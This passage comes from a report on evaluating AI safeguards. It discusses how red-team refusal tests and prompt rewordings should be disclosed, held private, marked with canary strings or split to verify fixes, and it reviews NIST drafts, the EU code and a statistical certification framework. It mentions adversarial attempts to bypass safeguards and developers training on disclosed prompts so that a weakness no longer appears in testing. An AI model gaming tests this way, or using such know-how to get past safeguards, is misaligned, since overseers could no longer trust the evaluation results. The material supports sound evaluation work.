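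If a report publishes only an aggregate map like those in *Manifold of Failure*, attackers can still see which styles of request are worth trying, and other teams can't retest a cell because they don't have its prompts. Leaving out the prompts does keep their exact wording out of training data, and the map still gives researchers a rough idea of where to look.

One compromise evaluators use is to keep some or all of the test private. In July, Defense One (2026) reported on a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet cover refusals.

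A private set of prompts is harder to protect when the model runs on its developer's servers, because every test sends the prompts to the developer. Developers who sign the European Commission's code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators who test a model without such an agreement should assume that the developer may have their prompts.

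An easier protection is to include a marker string, like the canary string in the insider-trading publication. Developers can exclude documents that contain the string from training data. They can also check whether a finished model can reproduce it, which would be a sign that the model was exposed to marked documents. But a marker is easily missed or lost, and it doesn't prevent misuse.

Private disclosure means giving the full prompts to the developer, and perhaps to a regulator, while the public gets a summary. The EU code works this way for developers' own reports. Its AI Office receives a report without redactions, except those required by national security law, and the public gets a shorter version without material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. After a serious incident, such as a death or major disruption, the developer also has to analyse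 the cause, including the inputs and any bypassed safeguards. This duty doesn't apply to ordinary failures found in testing.

Private disclosure also has drawbacks. The public has to trust the summary. If the evaluator tells only one company, other companies whose models have the same weakness may not hear of it. The developer may also train on the disclosed prompts and then report that they no longer work.

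Evaluators can avoid that last problem by dividing the rewordings at random before disclosure. They give the developer half to study and keep the other half to test the fix. They can publish the counts for every wording, the judge's error rates and a few harmless examples. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret half (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) so they can later prove that they didn't choose the test prompts after seeing the new model. If the seed is dangerous, they have to withhold it as well, since anyone with the seed and the generator could recreate much of the set.

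### What official guidance asks for

The official documents call for careful records but contain little about rewording prompts. NIST released its draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 for comment until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as preliminary practices for voluntary use. The draft discusses prompt sensitivity and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, although changing the format can affect the results. It also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims.

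The Princeton researchers told NIST that this was not enough. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but could fail when an instruction was rephrased. They asked NIST to recommend repeated runs and systematic rephrasing, and to have evaluators report how much performance changes. Their own tests used five runs per task, which can expose an inconsistent agent but is too few to rule out a 10% failure probability.

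A second NIST document, AI 800-3, recommends analysing results with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how much of the variation in a score comes from each source. NIST applied them to 22 AI models on three benchmarks and reports that they quantified uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. If an evaluator collects several responses to each rewording of a prompt, the same approach could separate differences between rewordings from chance differences between responses.

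The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly treats prompt changes as a way to get a model's best performance. It says evaluators may need to adjust prompts to reduce refusals, which makes sense when they are measuring capability. But an evaluator mapping a failure region wants to know how often the model refuses, and adjusting prompts until it complies would spoil that measurement. Its guidance explicitly excludes refusal testing and other tests of safeguards.

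Developers who sign the European Commission's code must test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, including attempts to bypass them, and ensure that their evaluations are reproducible and valid outside the test. They must also explain how they ran and scored each evaluation and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, though the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are better than chosen ones, but five is very few. If 8% of the wordings in a test cause failures, as in the specimen, five random samples will include none of them 66% of the time.

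The code requires that results hold outside the test, which is a good reason to test several wordings of each request. But neither its reporting rules nor its appendix on evaluations mentions rewordings, so a developer could argue that one wording is enough.

### Setting a pass mark in advance

None of these documents specifies how often a system may fail. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to decide this before testing begins. Their April 2026 framework has two stages:

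1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of variation that the system must handle, $\varepsilon$. This range can include formatting, phrasing and sensor noise.
2. The developer samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than $\delta$.

This makes variation in wording part of the definition of a pass, which none of the official documents does. The authority would have to publish the range of rewordings a chatbot must handle, and anyone could repeat the test against that range.

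The framework can also combine several neighbourhoods according to how often people use them. If $\omega_i$ is the share of use that falls in range $\varepsilon_i$, the total failure probability is approximately

$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i)$$

Suppose 70% of the bookshop's questions are tidy sentences that fail 1% of the time, 20% contain typing errors and fail 3% of the time, and 10% are in other languages and fail 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.3%, so the chatbot would miss a target of 2%. The questions in other languages would account for more failures than either of the other groups.

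The second stage is less convincing. For the upper bound, Levy and Perl use gRoMA, an extension of RoMA that averages its estimates over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. To pass at a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, a system needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

inputs, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. For a target of 1% at 99% confidence, that is about 23,000 inputs, while an exact binomial calculation needs only 459 independent tests with no failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are conservative.

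The paper's worked example is an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours of operation. If the test had to establish a rate of one in a billion per input, the formula would require about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ inputs. Running them at a million per second would take 73,000 years. The example is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no test results for a real braking system.

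For language models, RoMA's assumption that scores are normally distributed often fails when the changes are typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest certifying only the range of changes for which the assumption holds, and clearly marking the rest as uncertified. That is honest, but the certificate would then leave out errors that customers make every day. The framework also excludes deliberate attacks, and they warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so that an unsafe system is certified.

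The first stage would still be useful without the second. If an authority published a standard range of rewordings for customer-service chatbots and a generator that samples from it, evaluators could use ordinary binomial intervals instead of RoMA. Their results would all refer to the same neighbourhood.
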